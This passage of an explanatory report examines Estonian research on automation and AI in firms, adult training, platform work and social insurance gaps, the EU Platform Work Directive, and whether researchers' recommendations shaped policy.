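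The Tartu researchers explain in Sirp that they combined data from Statistics Estonia, the business register, the register of employees and surveys of innovation and information technology. They estimated a production function, which relates a firm's output to its inputs, and tested whether technology and reorganisation reinforce each other, meaning that making both changes adds more than the sum of the gains from each alone. In manufacturing, automation alone adds 6.3 per cent and automation with reorganisation adds 9.3, so the two reinforce each other only if reorganisation alone adds less than about 3 per cent. The presentation has no figure for that. In services the corresponding difference is almost 16 points, so reorganisation alone could add more and the two would still reinforce each other.

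The results for AI are less certain than those for automation in manufacturing, since they are statistically significant only at the weakest of the three levels marked in the table. The data also end in 2023, so they mostly cover older kinds of AI and provide little evidence about systems that write software. Firms that reorganise may also be better managed in other ways, which could explain some of the gain.

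Still, the study is relevant to an assumption behind the scenarios, that scarce capital keeps Estonian firms from modernising. The researchers found that financial constraints had no substantial effect on whether firms adopted information and communication technology, and that earlier experience with technology mattered more. Lack of money could still delay automation of the kind Vallistu describes, because a factory robot costs far more than most software. But even a firm that has the money may not benefit if it doesn't change how people work.

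Tiwari, in *Automation in an Open, Catching-Up Economy*, used data on all Estonian firms and found that labour received a larger share of value added in firms that automated than in those that didn't. Research on developed economies had found the opposite. The Estonian firms that automated may still have cut jobs, but the larger share is hard to reconcile with the idea that automation simply reduces workers' income.

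The evidence on pay supports the Centre's emphasis on cooperation. Workers who combine social, cognitive and technical skills earn about 6 per cent more than those with a narrower range, Vahter told AM. Männasoo and colleagues also report pay premiums for individual social skills in firms that invest in automation, from 23 per cent for teamwork to 49 per cent for resolving complaints. These figures cover 2011–2023. They don't show how much a training course would raise anyone's pay, because people who deal with complaints or negotiate agreements often have more senior jobs, and their employers might pay them more anyway.

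### Who takes part in training

A larger share of adults takes part in lifelong learning in Estonia than in the EU on average, but most of them are already well educated, The Baltic Times reports. Women aged 25–49 with higher education are the most active. Men with only basic education and people with reduced work capacity rarely take part, although many of them would probably find it hardest to get another job if they lost a routine one.

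The Centre's new study of lifelong learning is due in spring 2027. It will identify the main uncertainties up to 2050 and develop scenarios for the employment and learning of older people, with particular attention to how workers over 50 can keep their skills up to date. Statistics Estonia now expects people over 65 to make up 27 per cent of the population by 2050, up from 20 per cent today. The projection used for the 2018 study had the share reaching 27 per cent by 2040.

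Poor health may limit what training can achieve. Eneli Kindsiko, an expert at the Centre, says Estonians tend to live their last 20 years with health limitations, which often begin before the official retirement age. A 60-year-old warehouse worker with a bad back might learn new software but still need shorter hours or a different kind of job.

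## New forms of work, social protection and the advice to policymakers

Much of Estonia's social protection is based on a regular wage from one employer, so a worker who moves to shorter hours or a different kind of job may lose insurance cover. The Centre's study also looked at people in atypical work, meaning work outside a permanent full-time employment contract. This includes project contracts, self-employment and platform work, in which an online platform matches workers with customers.

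### Why insurance tied to an employer leaves gaps

Masso and colleagues define social insurance as a scheme funded by workers' contributions, in which the right to a benefit depends on having worked and contributed. Estonia relies on this model more than most of the EU. Earmarked taxes and contributions covered 79.4 per cent of its social protection spending, compared with an EU average of 54 per cent.

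An employer makes such a scheme easy to run by paying the contributions, reporting a regular wage and confirming when a job has ended. Vallistu, drawing on work by the OECD, points out that without an employer, someone else has to pay the employer's share, the scheme has to decide how to count an income that changes every month, and it is unclear what losing a job means for a person who has only clients.

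A woman might earn €500 a month from a part-time employment contract and €350 from each of two platforms, where she works as a self-employed driver and courier. These amounts are invented, but health and unemployment insurance in Estonia do depend on contributions. If only her employer pays into unemployment insurance, the scheme covers €500 of her €1,200. If one platform closes her account, she loses 29 per cent of her income, but she is not unemployed because she still has her employer and the other platform.

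Irregular hours can add to the problem. Suppose her contract pays €700 a month for half the year and €300 a month for the other half, and a hypothetical scheme covers anyone with at least €450 of insured pay a month. She has cover for only six months if the scheme checks each month separately, but for the whole year if it uses her average monthly pay of €500.

Employers sometimes have practical reasons to avoid employment contracts. In 2018, Estonian law required these contracts to specify working hours, which businesses with unpredictable demand could not always promise. A service contract gave both sides more freedom, but the worker had fewer social guarantees.

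Social protection in Estonia already had gaps in 2018. According to Masso and colleagues, 43 per cent of the registered unemployed received no unemployment benefit, which was close to the EU average. Fourteen per cent of working-age people had no health insurance, whereas most EU and OECD countries covered almost everyone.

Having several clients also makes working time hard to control. Drivers quoted in ERR News' *Study* said that some apps force them to rest, but they can switch to a competitor because the platforms don't share information. Some drivers from outside Tallinn rent a car for the weekend, work from Friday evening to Sunday lunchtime and sleep in the car when orders are slow. These are individual accounts, so they don't show how common such hours are.

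The state can lose money too. About 17,000 people moved from traditional employment to poorly insured work in 2017. Masso and colleagues used tax data to estimate that a worker without higher education who made this move paid €2,298 less in direct taxes on average, mostly because of lower social tax. If such a worker instead left Estonia or stopped working for a year, the state lost €5,951.

However, the state collected €3,939 a year more from each graduate who became their own employer, once the researchers included the tax on dividends. This was partly because these graduates went on paying themselves more in wages than the researchers had expected. But people who set up on their own in good times probably already had clients, which might not be true of people who become self-employed because they have lost their jobs.

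### Atypical work in the four scenarios

Vallistu expects new forms of work to spread for different reasons in each scenario:

| Scenario | Atypical work | Social risks |
|---|---|---|
| Talent hub Tallinn | Specialists choose project and virtual work; low-skilled people take insecure platform work out of need | Unequal pay; regional and ethnic segregation |
| Global village of nomads | Little at first; later, platform, part-time and virtual work to make up for lost income | Unemployment crisis, greater inequality, problems with integration |
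| New world of work | Limits on migration encourage it, but weak demand may hold it back | Rising unemployment and a large fall in social protection coverage |
| Self-reliant Estonia | Employers form virtual teams to cope with the labour shortage | Few at first; slow development limits both inequality and prosperity |

The biggest institutional change comes in the Talent hub Tallinn scenario. Specialists there work in temporary networks that form around a problem and then dissolve, so the words "job" and "career" lose their meaning. Labour law and social protection then centre on the person instead of the job.

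Vallistu doesn't explain how such a system would work. The employer and both platforms in the example could pay into a single record in the woman's name, so that all €1,200 counted. The loss of one client would then show up as a fall in income. But the insurer would still need to know whether she had lost the client or had decided to take the summer off.

Individual savings accounts would avoid that question, because people would draw on their own money. But they wouldn't spread risk across people. A courier on a low income would save little, and a long illness could empty the account.

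The project's research on virtual work suggests that flexibility has drawbacks even for people who have enough work. According to Vallistu's summary, Holts found that virtual work had intensified a shift of risk from employers to workers. For many people this could mean more stress, health risks and fewer opportunities to improve their skills. Having fewer such opportunities would be a problem in the Talent hub Tallinn scenario, where people have to keep learning. No findings from the project's study of workers' legal status could be found.

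The Centre's researchers didn't entirely agree on which scenarios would have the most irregular work. Masso and colleagues associate it mainly with Global village of nomads and Self-reliant Estonia. Vallistu also expects frequent gaps in employment and income in Talent hub Tallinn. If Vallistu is right, the case for rules that accommodate irregular income is stronger, because they would be useful in at least three of the four scenarios.

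### How many people work through platforms?

At the end of 2018 the Centre took part in a survey of platform work in 12 European countries. Its partners were the University of Hertfordshire, the polling company Ipsos MORI, the trade union federation UNI Europa and FEPS, a European political foundation. The survey used a representative sample of 2,000 people in Estonia, according to am.ee. Among platform workers, 39 per cent were aged 18–24 and 38 per cent were 25–34. The Centre warned that some people worked very long hours to cover their financial needs, which harmed their family life and safety.

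A second survey followed in 2021. It found that 7 per cent of the working-age population, about 56,000 people, did platform work every week, as ERR News reported in *Almost 56,000 people regularly working via online platforms in Estonia*. Nearly 100,000 did it at least once a month, and over 160,000 had done it at least once in the past year. For most of them it was additional work. The number who did it occasionally had grown since 2018.

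These figures are high by European standards. If 56,000 people are 7 per cent of the working-age population, 160,000 are about 20 per cent. Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, puts platform work at 2 to 5 per cent of EU employment and cites a 2022 Eurostat pilot survey in which 3 per cent of people aged 15–64 had done any platform work in the previous 12 months. Estonia may well have more platform work than the average country, but the sevenfold difference is probably due in large part to how the surveys defined and measured it.

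Estimates for the whole EU vary just as much. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) puts the number of people working through apps at about 43 million. Eurofound's range would mean only 4 to 10 million, based on roughly 200 million people in work in the EU.

One reason for high estimates is that respondents misunderstand the question. The OECD describes a German telephone survey in which 2.9 per cent of adults said they had worked through a platform at some point. Many of them could not name the platform, or named something that was not one, such as a job search website. Correcting for this reduced the share to 0.85 per cent. Correcting an error of the same proportion in Estonia would reduce the estimate of 56,000 weekly platform workers to about 16,000, though nobody has shown that the Estonian error was that large.

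Online surveys can also be biased, because they miss people who rarely use the internet and because members of paid survey panels are already used to earning small sums online. In defence of the higher figures, statistics that focus on people's main jobs can overlook a few hours of weekend driving, and most Estonian platform work was a sideline. But that can't explain the gap with Eurostat's pilot, which covered any platform work over a whole year. The 2021 survey is therefore better evidence that platform work was widespread as a sideline than of exactly how many people did it.

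Three Estonian universities examined platform workers' insurance directly in a more recent study commissioned by the Centre and the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications. BB.LV's *When Working on an Internet Platform Becomes a Trap* (2025) reports the first results. Among regular platform workers, 14 per cent had no health insurance. Only 32 per cent had unemployment insurance, and 31 per cent paid into the state pension system.

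An ordinary job would normally provide both health and unemployment cover, so the difference between the two probably means that many of these people get their health insurance in some other way, for instance as students. If so, people whose platform work is "additional" aren't necessarily protected by a regular job.

### The EU directive and Estonia's new law

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive addresses one cause of these gaps, disputes over whether platform workers are employees. Its main tool is a rebuttable presumption of employment, as Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026) explains. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. In the earlier example, employee status at one platform would raise the woman's insured income from €500 to €850.

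The directive also covers software that assigns or assesses work. Workers have the right to receive information about such systems, to have a person review significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Platforms must also declare work in the country where people do it.

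Estonia was one of the few countries to adopt the necessary laws by the deadline of 2 December 2026. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli listed only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so. Stawiska (2026) put the final number at four in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*. Деловые ведомости reported in November that the Estonian act requires platforms to explain how automated decisions affect workers and makes those decisions easier to contest.

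The act may change less than its supporters hope. While it was still a bill, the ride-hailing company Bolt and the delivery company Wolt expected to carry on without serious changes, according to Деловые ведомости's *Новые требования к платформам не пугают Bolt и Wolt* (2026) ("new requirements for platforms do not scare Bolt and Wolt").

A legal analysis that the Centre commissioned found that most court disputes in Europe ended with the platform worker classed as an employee, after which the platforms changed how they organised the work, Деловые ведомости reported in June 2026. A worker can therefore win in court without securing the same status for people who join the platform later. The presumption of employment depends on direction and control, so a platform that gives its couriers more freedom has a better chance of keeping them self-employed. Those couriers might gain some real independence,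 but their insurance would be no better.

### What the researchers recommended

Vallistu's article doesn't contain a list of recommendations. The shift to person-centred protection, for instance, is something that happens in Talent hub Tallinn, and Vallistu doesn't say that parliament should bring it about. The most explicit advice comes from Masso and colleagues, whom the Centre commissioned from two outside research organisations, Praxis and Centar. It is therefore safer to treat it as the researchers' advice than as the Centre's official position. They made five main points:

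- Where work and income are irregular, longer reference periods and individual savings accounts would help more people qualify for insurance.
- Where unemployment is long-term, as in New world of work, the state should introduce minimum protection that doesn't depend on having worked.
- Estonia should already be considering how to fund social protection in future, either through higher social tax and unemployment insurance rates or from other state revenue.
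- When money is short, benefits should go to those who need them most, but very precise targeting can cost too much to administer.
- Private insurance shouldn't replace the state system, because Estonia is too small for enough insurers to compete.

The researchers rejected replacing the whole social protection system with a basic income, an unconditional payment to everyone, either then or in the near future. They mentioned a negative income tax, under which the state pays households whose income falls below a set level, only as an idea from the wider debate.

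Some of this advice conflicts. Higher social tax would raise money but give firms another reason to replace employees with machines or self-employed contractors. Targeted benefits cost less than universal ones, but they usually shrink as a person earns more, which weakens the incentive to work. That would be a particular problem in the Talent hub Tallinn scenario, for which the researchers wanted taxes and benefits to encourage people to work more.

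Lawmakers also have to decide whether they want more atypical work. Masso, Järve and colleagues (2018) point out in *Tööga seotud sotsiaalse kaitse riskid Eesti tööturu muutuste taustal* that social protection can adapt to changes in work, but can also encourage or discourage them. Longer reference periods would make irregular work safer, and some employers might then offer more of it.

The advice on other subjects was more limited. Masso and colleagues said that people would need help to move into new or more productive jobs, above all in New world of work and Self-reliant Estonia. In Talent hub Tallinn, Vallistu made lower unemployment depend on state-supported retraining but did not specify a policy. Neither recommended admitting more or fewer foreign workers. One could conclude from the scenarios that Estonia should recruit specialists and be wary of relying on cheap labour, but the Centre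 did not give that advice.

### Did the advice influence policy?

Parliament and the ministries are not known to have based any law, budget decision or committee resolution on the 2018 scenarios. The new platform act deals with a problem the Centre had studied for years, but the directive required Estonia to pass it, and the government included it in its programme in June 2025. The government was already planning changes to employment contract law in June 2018, so even a later reform that resembled the Centre's ideas could have had a separate origin.

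The use of the Centre's research on platform work is easier to trace. The economy ministry helped to commission and pay for the 2025 study, which BB.LV describes as a continuation of the research from 2018 and 2021. According to ERR News, the later research on drivers used the Centre's estimates of how many people do platform work. Neither case shows that the Centre's evidence changed a rule.

The link to unemployment insurance is weaker. Piirits, Koppel and colleagues (2022) analysed unemployment insurance in a study on the social ministry's website. Several of them had also worked on the Centre's 2018 study of social protection and may have carried ideas over from it, but shared authors are not evidence that the ministry followed the earlier advice.
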